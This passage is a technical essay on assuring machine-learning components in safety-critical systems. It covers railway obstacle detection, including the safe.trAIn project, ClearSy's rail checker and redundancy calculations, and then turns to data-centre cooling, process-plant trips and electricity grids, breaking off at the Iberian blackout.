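The railway software standard, EN 50716, lists machine learning in a table of techniques for software architecture and discusses it in Annex C. For Basic Integrity, the table makes no recommendation for or against it. In April 2026, CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment for comment by 26 June. The draft contains clarifications and guidance, but no new technical requirements. Under the draft, if a learned function needs a SIL, the supplier must develop the software of the model and the training algorithm to the standard, then add measures for the training process and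 the trained result.

CENELEC doesn't say which measures would be enough. The draft names four problems that it isn't yet confident anyone can solve, even with techniques now under development:

- making the training data sufficiently complete and accurate,
- verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse,
- checking that the model has learned the right function, and
- dealing with deliberately misleading inputs and with models that don't learn causes.

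TR 5469 covers all industries and classifies technology in two ways. The class depends on how well existing methods suit the technology. Class I technology can follow existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III had no known adequate methods when the report appeared. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. The usage level depends on what the technology does. The metro examples in the table are illustrative.

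| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible metro example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety function | A camera system that stops the train for a person |
| A2 | Works within a safety system without making its decisions | Fault diagnosis in the ATP |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety system | A tool that writes or checks ATP software |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned driver that triggers the ATP more often |
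| D | Is outside it and can't affect it | A timetable planner isolated from the protection |

A learned driver behind an ATP may belong in level C rather than level D. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, which is the same problem as a trip device that is triggered too often. The report's scheme allows learning during operation only at level D, so a driver at level C would have to finish training before use.

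TR 5469 is informative, so nobody can comply with it as a supplier complies with EN 50129. Nemko, a certification company, describes it as a foundation for a planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second part gives guidance, including on conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system. The third part contains examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft in April 2026.

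The most detailed method for writing the safety case is AMLAS, from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the model's role in the system and the hazards to which it could contribute.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Justify the data for training and testing.
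4. Justify how the team trained and selected the model.
5. Verify the model on inputs that it didn't see in training.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements in the complete system.

Each stage has an argument template, which the team fills in with its own claims and evidence. If a test in stage 5 shows that a road-sign detector confuses 30 mph with 60 mph in poor light, the team may have to return to the requirements or collect more data. Paterson and colleagues stress that safety differs from reliability or performance, because the same error can be harmless in one system and fatal in another.

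AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before use. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by experts from companies including Airbus, Thales and the French railway SNCF, has the same scope. Camera systems usually fall within it, but most learned controllers that drive trains don't, because they learn by trial and error.

### Good process and a low failure rate

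A team could follow all six stages of AMLAS and find that its model misses one person in 100. The safety case would document this weakness thoroughly without making the model safer. Process guidance sets out which questions engineers should answer and what evidence they should collect, but the model's measured performance may still be too poor for its intended use.

Defenders of learned models could fairly reply that SIL 4 is only a convention about effort for conventional software, so the industry could agree on a similar one for training. TS 22440 may be a step in that direction. But the existing convention relies on reviewers who can read a small program and on engineers who correct every dangerous error they find, so no known dangerous errors should remain after SIL 4 development. A learned model for a difficult task usually still makes errors in its final test. Assessors therefore have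 a measured error rate, and they can't reasonably assume a lower one just because the team worked carefully.

If a single model isn't good enough, engineers can combine several. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe this redundancy as the option when engineers know neither a safe back-up nor safe limits for the output. The models should come from different teams, with different training data, labelling rules and sensors.

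Suppose two models each miss one person in 100, and the train stops if either of them detects somebody. If their errors are independent, the pair misses one person in 10,000. If 10% of the situations that defeat one model also defeat the other, the pair misses about one in 900, by the same calculation as for a barrier with shared causes of failure. In the ranges that EN 61508 uses for functions that act on demand, one model alone falls in SIL 1, the pair with shared errors in SIL 2, and the pair with independent errors in SIL 3. To do better than SIL 2, the engineers would have to find the conditions, such as fog or low sun, that defeat both models.

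## What happened when engineers tried to argue that learned obstacle detection is safe?

Engineers have worked out what a safety case for learned obstacle detection should contain, but they have not yet shown that a particular detector is safe enough for an open railway. The German project safe.trAIn listed 22 ways machine learning could undermine safety and identified how to deal with 17 of them. Four others remained open, and they largely determine whether good test results would carry over to a real track. ClearSy and the International Union of Railways (UIC) tried to avoid trusting the learned part by checking its output with conventional software. Their check works for many obstacles but could miss a person standing between the rails.

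### What the detector has to do

On a regional line, unlike on a fenced metro, walkers, cars and fallen trees can end up on the track, and many harmless objects stand right beside it. The detector has to tell obstacles from harmless objects, and the ATP can't correct it if it misses an obstacle.

safe.trAIn ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Its partners included Siemens, research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV assessment companies. In Siemens Mobility's final report, Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, explain that the partners wanted to develop a way of arguing for safety, not a finished product or a complete safety case.

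The system had to detect people on the track, and objects large enough to endanger the passengers. It divided the space ahead into three zones. In the outermost zone it only watched objects, in the next it prepared to react, and in the zone around the train's own path it reacted immediately. The system therefore had to find the track before it could decide how to react to an object. If it got the track's position wrong, it could recognise a person correctly and still put them in the wrong zone.

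The target was to miss no more than one dangerous obstacle in 100. The project chose a probability of failure on demand because a regional train meets such an obstacle less than once a year. This probability is

1 − detected / (detected + missed),

so a system that detects 297 of 300 obstacles just meets the target. Meller and colleagues equate 1% with SIL 2, and cite a 1993 estimate that drivers also fail 1% of the time. In EN 61508's ranges, however, exactly 1% falls just outside SIL 2, so a detector that only just met the target would be SIL 1.

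### Twenty-two concerns

The project assumes that existing standards already cover the conventional parts of the system, so engineers can complete the safety argument by showing that every problem specific to machine learning is under control. The project calls these problems "AI safety concerns". The table groups all 22, based on the evidence that *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes for each.

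| Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Poorly planned performance requirements, insufficient documentation, untrustworthy data sources, poorly understood data, poor design choices | Reviews and documentation |
| Biased data, inaccurate labels, unrepresentative data, badly divided training and test data | Measurements of data quality |
| A model that fits its training data too closely or too loosely, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Tests and analysis of the model |
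| Inadequate operational design domain, too little transparency | A structured process for defining the domain, records and a user manual |
| Hardware problems, integration problems, problems with data in operation | Tests on the target hardware, established software practice, field tests |
| Gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | Not shown to be mitigated |
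| Concept drift | Judged irrelevant |

Concept drift means a change in what the model is supposed to recognise. Zeller and Schnitzer exclude it because people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. They also warn that lists of concerns like this one are not claimed to be complete. This weakens the argument, because a concern missing from the list leaves no visible gap in the safety case.

### Turning a concern into a number

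A concern such as "lack of robustness" is too vague to test, so *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) breaks each concern into goals for a specific component, and then into requirements that are either met or not. The paper demonstrates this on the track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track.

The network learns from images that people have labelled. One person might label only the metal rails and another the whole track, and the network would learn a mixture of the two. The requirements against inaccurate labels include the following:

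- Annotators follow written guidelines and pass a test on them.
- A human inspector reviews more than a set percentage of the labels.
- Training the same model on inaccurate labels changes its score by no more than a set amount.
- Software searches for suspicious labels, and a person corrects those images or the team excludes them.

The score is the number of track pixels the network marks, divided by the number of pixels that are track, marked, or both. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,000, of which 900 are correct, the score is 900/1,100, or about 0.82.

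Schnitzer and colleagues leave the percentages and limits for teams of safety, AI and railway experts to set. This is the weakest step in the method, because a score for one component doesn't show how many people the train would fail to detect. On straight, level track, the image area covered by track beyond a given distance shrinks with the square of that distance. The track beyond 200 m covers only (10/200)², or 0.25%, of the pixels that the track beyond 10 m covers. A detector that missed everything beyond 200 m could therefore score 0.9975. A train at 100 km/h needs more than 400 m to stop, so the team would need a separate limit for distant track.

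To assess robustness, the method tests the detector under six types of disturbance, including sensor noise, bad weather, dirt on the lens and partly hidden objects. Real images of all these conditions are scarce, so engineers make synthetic ones by altering ordinary images, for example by darkening them. The project counted robustness as a concern it could address, but it could not show that the synthetic data used for part of the evidence was realistic enough.

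The team left out deliberate attacks on the camera images because it judged them extremely unlikely in its risk analysis. The only requirement for addressing these attacks is a written argument that experts approve.

### The four that stayed open

Engineers need simulated images because real trains rarely come close to hitting anyone. Schnitzer and colleagues propose checking that the model performs similarly on real and synthetic images, and that both produce similar activity inside the network. They include the second check because the first depends heavily on which images the team compares. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication showing that the differences between real and synthetic images are harmless, and safe.trAIn couldn't show it either. A direct comparison also needs real images of the dangerous situations, which engineers lack.

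The project lacked a sufficient method for finding corner cases, the unusual situations in which the detector might fail. It also needed a reliable way to detect, during operation, when a scene differs from anything in the training data. In *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) shows a monitor that correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box as unfamiliar. But a train should stop for a trolley on the rails and ignore a signal box beside them, and Zeller says that separating unfamiliar objects from the background remains unsolved.

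Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that average scores can hide rare situations in which the system consistently performs badly.

A detector should report low confidence when the image is noisy or the object unfamiliar, so that the train can slow down. Zeller and Schnitzer say the project didn't address how to show that a detector does this. The prototype estimated some uncertainties and passed them on when it combined data from its sensors, but Zeller describes this as only partly implemented.

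**Data drift** occurs when conditions change after training, for example when a railway clears the trees beside a line or a camera ages. A monitor would have to detect such changes and any resulting loss of performance while the train is running. Methods for doing this exist, but nobody had applied them to this train.

All four concern differences between the data engineers tested and the scenes the train will encounter. Seventeen out of 22 is therefore a weaker result than it sounds, because accurate labels and thorough documentation can't show that a model will recognise something its test data never contained.

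### The example safety case

The project's system-level safety case follows the structure of EN 50129, with additions for machine learning. Component-level diagrams connect each concern to its goals and evidence. The argument relies on a tailored development process, redundancy, tests, monitoring in service, and an understanding of why the system makes its decisions. Zeller says that these should compensate for each other's weaknesses, so engineers have to judge how far to rely on each.

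The redundancy comes from using different sensors (cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses) and detectors with and without AI. The designers had to decide how many detectors must register an object before the train reacts. Suppose two independent detectors each miss one person in ten. The pair misses one in 100 if either can stop the train and 19 in 100 if both must agree, but requiring agreement causes far fewer false alarms. The project combined the two rules to balance safety against unnecessary stops.

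To find out why the model reacts as it does, the team tested whether it had learned the concepts "human on rail" and "vehicle on rail". It had learned both, but their scores were identical, which Zeller interprets as the model responding to a context they share. This might be harmless, since both are obstacles, but a model that relies on the surroundings could do worse on a line that looks different.

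The project tested on simulated images and on recordings from the site of HVLE, a freight railway in Berlin, where a vehicle with sensors approached dummies of people and cars. It borrowed scenario-based testing from the car industry. In this method, engineers describe a situation in words, turn it into ranges of values such as distance and brightness, and then choose specific values to test.

The TÜV companies judged the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. They were also partners in the project, and they assessed the proposed way of showing that the detector is safe, not whether it is safe. Meller and colleagues give no measured miss rate. To support the 1% target with 95% confidence, the team would need about 300 independent encounters without a miss, and about 300 more for each important condition. The first 300 are feasible with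 dummies.

Two other German projects have been more cautious. Siemens Mobility is also working on AutomatedTrain, which develops driverless runs between depots and the stations where trains enter service. According to Meller and colleagues, it uses no AI for obstacle detection. ARTE, which is studying driverless operation on a line in Lower Saxony, relies mainly on conventional technology for its safety functions. Meller and colleagues argue that conventional automation isn't enough to recognise obstacles in open surroundings, so AutomatedTrain will be a useful test of that claim, at least for short runs.

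### A checker that only has to recognise rails

ClearSy, working for the UIC, gave the learned part a task whose answer conventional software can check. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, presents the design, which looks for free track instead of obstacles:

1. A neural network finds the track in an image from one camera and proposes a path.
2. A conventional program, the safety controller, looks for rails along the left and right edges of that path in an image from a second camera.
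3. The controller checks that the two lines are parallel, 1,435 mm apart (the standard track gauge), and no steeper or more sharply curved than a railway can be.
4. If everything fits, the controller calculates the distance to the end of the path. Otherwise it reports that no track is free.

The property to prove is that the reported distance never exceeds the distance that is actually free. The proof makes no assumption about the network, which could propose paths at random without making the train less safe. ClearSy trained its network on only 650 images from a train simulation game and reached an accuracy of about 90%. That accuracy would be far too low for a safety function, but here a bad proposal should only cause an unnecessary stop.

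The controller stays simple because checking a proposed path is much easier than finding one. It only has to look for edges along two given lines, so its developers can use the methods they already use for interlockings and ATP. The arrangement resembles a metro's protection layer, except that the controller needs camera images, which are much less reliable than a track circuit.

The controller can catch

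- a path that the network has invented where there are no rails,
- a path that continues through a fallen tree or a car that covers the rails, and
- a camera that has failed or moved, because the path from one camera then no longer fits the image from the other.

Henon acknowledges that accuracy was poor far from the train because the cameras had no zoom. Suppose a camera shows the rails 14.35 pixels apart at 100 m and 4.8 pixels apart at 300 m. To allow for a possible one-pixel error, the controller would have to report 93 m instead of 100 m, and 248 m instead of 300 m.

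A more serious problem is an obstacle that leaves both rails visible. Henon argues that only a free track can look like two parallel lines at the right spacing. Suppose an adult 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide stands midway between the rails, 100 m ahead on straight, level track, and the camera is 2.5 m above the middle of the track. In the image, the rails pass the person on both sides. The person hides them only between about 287 m and 312 m from the camera, where the rails appear closer together than the person is wide. A controller that looks only for rails could therefore report 287 m of free track. A child 1.2 m tall in the same place wouldn't hide any part of either rail.

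The proportions stay the same as the train approaches, so the controller's distance estimate would remain nearly three times the true distance. Mounting the camera above one rail would reduce the estimate from 287 m to about 148 m, which is still too far. The controller would also miss a person lying between the rails, a branch hanging over the track, or somebody about to step onto it.

Engineers could require the controller to confirm that the space between the rails is empty. A camera-based system would then have to recognise ballast and sleepers in every kind of light, which is much closer to the original problem. A lidar could instead check for anything that rises above the track bed, and Henon says that a real system would combine several sensors. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes the approach as compatible with the highest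 safety standards. That may be true of the controller's software, but a person can be on the track while both rails are visible, and proving the software correct doesn't rule that out.

### Six detectors on a freight train

Another approach accepts that individual detectors make mistakes and combines enough detectors to compensate. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated the risk for a driverless freight train travelling at up to 120 km/h. They chose this limit because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

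The engineers' basic module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module does too. The complete design has three such modules and a voter, which reports a clear track only if all three modules do. Under the engineers' assumptions, the design wrongly reports a clear track less than once in ten million hours, even if it uses only cameras. They conclude that such a detector could already be certified for slow freight trains.

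The result depends on the channels failing independently. If each of the six channels independently missed one obstacle in 100, all six would miss the same obstacle only once in 10¹² encounters. But if fog blinded every camera in one encounter in 1,000, the system would miss at least one obstacle in 1,000, a billion times as often, and adding more cameras wouldn't help. The design partly counters this with sensors that detect their own degradation, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the risk further.

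They require a statistical test of independence, which needs a lot of data. Two independent channels that each miss one obstacle in 100 would both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. Even if joint misses were ten times as frequent, at once in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 independent encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a way to test whether the neural network has learned every kind of obstacle. They divide the images that it recognises as obstacles into classes, then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. If many images fit none of the classes, the engineers retrain the network and start again. The mathematics is that of collecting a full set of picture cards. With 100 equally common classes, it takes about

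100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

draws on average. But if one class makes up only one image in 10,000, the average rises to at least 10,000 draws. The method also assumes that the database contains the kinds of obstacle that trains really meet, so it doesn't solve the problem of corner cases.

The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour is also open to question. Gleirscher and colleagues justify it partly by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. A freight train does carry fewer people, but someone standing on the track is in the same danger from either train.

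### Measuring the driver

If a detector has to be as good as a driver, then driver performance has to be measured. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) reports 711 measurements of 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 cm wide, at simulated speeds of up to 160 km/h. The researchers recorded each driver's reaction time and distance from the cube.

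Drivers probably did better in the experiment than they would in normal service, because they knew that cubes would appear and met several in half an hour. A regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The published data also omit how many cubes the drivers missed altogether, which is the most important figure for comparing them with a 1% target.

Tagiew and Balaji also collected detection distances from earlier work. The table adds the highest speed from which a train could stop within each distance, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 1 m/s². The figures for trees and rocks come from Japanese accident records, which probably understate how far away drivers detect obstacles, because an obstacle seen early rarely causes an accident. The other figures come from German field experiments.

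| Object | Typical detection distance | Highest speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | 97 km/h |
| Car | 300 m | 83 km/h |
| Person | 240 m | 74 km/h |
| Person or car at night | Under 60 m | Under 34 km/h |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | 34 km/h |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | 23 km/h |

Even an attentive driver at 160 km/h often can't stop in time. Tagiew and Balaji cite a study of accidents in an unnamed European region, which found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and only 12% in all conditions. A driver can see an obstacle and still hit it, so these figures are consistent with the estimate that drivers fail 1% of the time. But a detector that only matched human eyesight would not prevent most of these collisions.

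Public results for learned detectors are harder to find. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), an October survey, describes deployment as the least documented part of its field. Some newer work deals with what happens after a detector fails. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) reports on technology, tested on an HVLE track, that detects when a train has run over something. This can't prevent the collision, but it could help on an unattended train, which has nobody in the cab to feel the impact and call for help.

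### As good as a driver, or a fixed failure rate?

Comparing a detector with a driver has a practical advantage under EU law. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can serve as the reference system under the common safety method, so a proposer could show that a detector is at least as good without estimating every risk from scratch. The method requires the two to have similar functions and interfaces, and experts generally accept that a colour camera is similar to an eye. Because a lidar isn't, a detector that uses one may need to be justified another way. The simplest legal route therefore favours cameras, even though a different type of sensor is one of the best defences against shared failures.

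Braband was less optimistic about reference systems. At the start of ATO-RISK, the German project on acceptable risk, he expected many hazards to need an explicit risk analysis instead. Foreste and colleagues later found that they did.

The comparison also ignores how errors are distributed. Equal miss rates can mean different risks, because drivers get tired or look away at different moments, while all trains with the same model share its blind spots.

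A fixed hourly failure rate is easier to compare with other safety functions, but it depends on how often trains meet obstacles. Suppose a train runs 5,000 hours a year and meets one dangerous obstacle in that time. If it misses one in 100, the rate is

1/5,000 × 1/100 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is 20 times the target that Gleirscher and colleagues use. The two targets would agree only if a train met an obstacle once in 20 years. This may be part of the reason why Meller and colleagues cite ATO-RISK in support of SIL 2, while Gleirscher and colleagues cite it for SIL 3 as the strictest level required, with weaker levels possible under certain conditions.

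A poor detector can also meet an hourly rate on a quiet line, where hardly anyone goes near the track. Someone has to define what counts as an obstacle, and *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) points out that national authorities may set different minimum sizes and detection criteria. Tagiew's *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) proposes a common measure that could help predict the number of accidents for a given detector and operating conditions.

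A better standard is probably a driver's performance in each important condition, with a separate limit on how often the whole fleet may miss the same thing. A detector would then have to match a driver at night and in fog as well as on average, so a railway couldn't offset a dangerous weakness with many easy detections in sunshine. This requires much better data on drivers. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving the miss rate, which is still missing, from the raw recordings or running further experiments.

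## Which infrastructure lacks a safe state like a stopped train?

Electricity grids and water systems lack a safe state like a stopped train. Disconnecting a generator or line protects it but puts more strain on the rest of the grid. On 28 April 2025, a chain of such disconnections blacked out Spain and Portugal. A waterworks can stop for only a few hours before its tanks run empty. Data-centre cooling can't simply stop either, but it can return to conventional control, and the servers can shut down if that fails. Process plants come closest to the metro, because most have a shutdown state and separate equipment that can force them into it.

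Learned controllers already run some cooling systems and a few chemical processes. For grids and waterworks, the public evidence comes mostly from simulation.

### What the metro arrangement relies on

A metro can put an untrusted controller in charge of a train's speed because five conditions are true:

- The train can reach a safe state in a known time. From 80 km/h, on the pessimistic assumptions used earlier, it stops in about 25 seconds.
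- Simple, trusted sensors can measure the danger, which depends on positions, speeds and the state of the points.
- The environment is controlled. Very little gets onto a fenced track.
- The protection works without the controller's help.
- The effects of a shutdown stay local. The trains behind a stopped train have to stop too, but that is also safe.

The table applies these conditions to four other kinds of infrastructure.

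| Condition | Data-centre cooling | Process plant | Electricity grid | Water supply and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state in a known time | Conventional cooling, or servers off | Usually a shutdown, but some reactions need continued cooling | None for the whole grid | A stop is safe only until the tanks are empty |
| Simple sensors | Yes, for temperature | Mostly, for pressure, temperature and level | For each piece of equipment, but not for the risk of a cascade | For chlorine and pressure, but not for bacteria |
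| Controlled environment | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Independent protection | Yes, if engineers keep it separate | Yes, under IEC 61511 | For equipment, not for the whole grid | For pumps and chemical dosing |
| Local effects | Depends on what the servers do | Usually | No | No |
| What survives of the metro arrangement | Fixed limits, fallback and thermal cut-outs | Nearly all of it | Checks on commands before the grid carries them out | Local trips, plus time for people to act |

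A train's brakes need no power to stop it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls a protective action passive if it only isolates equipment or removes its power. An active measure, such as emergency cooling, must keep working as long as the danger lasts. The electricity and water it needs become part of the protection system and must be about as reliable as the rest of it. Much of the difficulty outside metros comes from depending on these supplies.

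### Cooling a data centre

In 2016, Google and its AI lab DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which applied the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict the effects of possible settings, and chose those that would save the most energy within the safety limits. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30% better nine months later.

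The safeguards resembled a Simplex system. The learned controller discarded settings whose effects it predicted with low confidence and checked the rest against limits the operators had written. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own limits. If the learned controller broke a limit, or an operator switched it off, the system switched gradually to conventional rules. Google also restricted the controller to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings.

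Researchers disagree about whether to call Google's controller reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane call their own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to Google's. The label matters little for safety, because a trained network's predictions determined the settings either way.

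Luo and colleagues tested their controller for three months at each of two sites, a university and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It alternated daily with Trane's conventional controller and used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, after allowing for weather and cooling demand. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the comparison was fair.

The learned controller chose 12 settings, subject to 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the results, such as temperatures. Every five minutes it checked 100,000 permitted combinations and rejected any that its network predicted would break a limit on the results. Software can guarantee that the first 59 limits are met by never sending a forbidden setting. Meeting the other 24 depends on the network's predictions, and the controller sometimes broke them, about as often as the conventional controller did.

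The limits were also harder to write than a train's. Building managers could tell whether a given situation was acceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted setting. The *Survey* notes that the controller handed over to the conventional rules when it had no safe action.

The thermometers also drifted. When only one chiller was running, its outlet and the common pipe it fed should have been at nearly the same temperature, but their readings differed, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. The learned controller partly compensated for such errors, but a fixed temperature limit can't, so a cut-out needs its own thermometer and a margin for drift.

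The fallback also has to start quickly enough. Suppose a hall contains 2,000 m³ of air and its servers give off 1 MW of heat. Heating that air by 1°C takes about 2.4 MJ, so if cooling stopped and nothing else absorbed heat, the air would warm by 10°C in

10 × 2.4 / 1 = 24 seconds.

Racks and walls slow this down in practice. A tank with 50 m³ of chilled water would help much more. If the water can warm by 6°C before it is too warm to use, the tank can absorb about 1,260 MJ, enough for 21 minutes. However, the pumps and fans that move the heat into the water still need backup power.

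As a last resort, processors slow down and then switch off when their built-in sensors detect overheating, regardless of what the cooling controller commands, much as an ATP brakes a train regardless of what the ATO commands. This protects the hardware, but the consequences for people depend on what was running on it. Interrupting an emergency-call system, unlike interrupting a video, may cause harm.

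Learned control of cooling has since spread. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning reduced energy and water use in the company's data centres. Phaidra, a start-up co-founded by Jim Gao, used AI to control liquid cooling on production Nvidia hardware in March 2026, according to its *News & announcements*. Such hardware produces more heat in less space, so the cooling controller has less time to correct a mistake.

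Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are often not comparable and may not predict what another operator would save. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) adds that researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves. It also describes a controller that first imitated existing control and then had its unsafe actions corrected. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that was only penalized for breaking them, which supports the case for a separate filter.

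*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a cautious path to live use. Engineers train the controller and build its safety limits in simulation, then test it with real hardware. The controller then runs in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, calculating commands that aren't carried out. It takes control in stages only after these tests. Engineers can spot strange commands in shadow mode, but can't see how the building would have responded to them.

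### Process plants and their separate trips

Process engineers separated control from protection long before anyone proposed learned controllers. Their standard, IEC 61511 (British edition: BSI's *Functional safety*, 2017), distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which acts when the plant leaves its safe limits. For example, if the pressure in a vessel rises too far, a dedicated sensor signals a dedicated computer, which closes the supply valve. In a metro, the ATO corresponds to the control system and the ATP to the safety system.

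The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives several reasons for separating the control system from the safety system. Separation reduces failures with a common cause, keeps intruders who reach the control system away from the safety system, and limits how much engineers have to analyse. Engineers also change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without touching the safety system. This is particularly useful for a learned controller that needs retraining.

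Suppliers used to provide control and safety systems with no connection between them. In modern plants the two often share a network, sometimes share an engineering workstation, and in a few plants run on the same computer. The Association accepts these designs but says they need more evidence of independence, and it recommends separate teams, documents and test procedures. A learned controller that can reach the shared workstation would be a good reason to return to separate workstations for control and safety.

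HSE does not let a site claim that a control system outside the safety system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years), which is the same boundary as for Basic Integrity on a railway. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which covers major-hazard sites, also requires a site's safety report to link each safety instrumented system directly to the hazard it protects against. A learned controller can therefore be installed in a plant without any claim that it is unusually reliable, provided it doesn't trigger the trips more often than the safety case allows.

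The best-documented example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, at an ENEOS Materials plant that makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and its supplier, Yokogawa, automated this work. They trained a controller on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted.

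In early 2022 the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it kept working through nearly a year of tests, despite outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C. It also reports that the controller used 40% less steam than the plant had used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The saving would probably be smaller at a plant that already has good automatic control.

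According to Control Global, the column has run under learned control for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the controller off. ENEOS's production technology manager, Yoshiro Sakura, says the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

That was the right decision, because even this record says little about rare failures. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so with no failures the 95% limit is

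3 / 35,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which doesn't reach even the 10⁻⁵ that HSE allows for ordinary control.

Yokogawa (2025) reports that several learned agents now jointly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system so that the system's safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa supplied the technology in both plants and sponsored the Control Global article. None of these accounts includes how often the trips had to act, which would be the most useful figure for a safety case.

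Shutting down isn't safe for every process. Some reactions release heat and speed up as they get hotter. Suppose a reactor at 80°C produces 100 kW of heat, and that output doubles with every 10°C rise. Its cooling water is at 70°C and removes 10 kW for each degree the reactor is hotter than the water.

| Reactor temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 100 kW | 100 kW | Steady |
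| 85°C | 141 kW | 150 kW | Cools back towards 80°C |
| 90°C | 200 kW | 200 kW | Tipping point |
| 95°C | 283 kW | 250 kW | Keeps heating up |

Above 90°C, closing the feed valve may not help, because the reactor already contains enough material to keep reacting. The trip has to act well below that temperature, and the cooling has to continue afterwards. If the cooling fails, even 80°C is unsafe, and engineers need another active measure, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction.

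With such a measure in place, nearly all of the metro arrangement still applies. Process engineers share the railway's concern about restarting. HSE says that a trip shouldn't reset itself without good justification, so a plant normally stays shut down until somebody decides to restart it.

### Why disconnecting can spread a grid failure

Grid equipment has its own fail-safe protection. If a line carries too much current or a generator's voltage gets too high, a relay disconnects it within a fraction of a second. But when a line is disconnected, the electricity it was carrying immediately has to flow somewhere else.

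Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each carrying 300 MW and able to carry 400 MW. If one disconnects, the other two carry 450 MW each and are overloaded. When a protective relay disconnects one of these, the last line has to carry 900 MW. Its relay then disconnects it too, which cuts off the city even though each relay has protected its own line.

Operators prevent this by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single element, which engineers call the N-1 rule. In this example they would limit the total to 800 MW, which two lines could carry. The rule gives less protection when a second failure follows quickly. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line. An unexpected drop in generation followed within minutes and led to growing overloads, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association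 of Europe's transmission operators.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout spread through high voltage rather than through overloaded lines. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, while generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it. Voltage rises when equipment absorbs too little of it.

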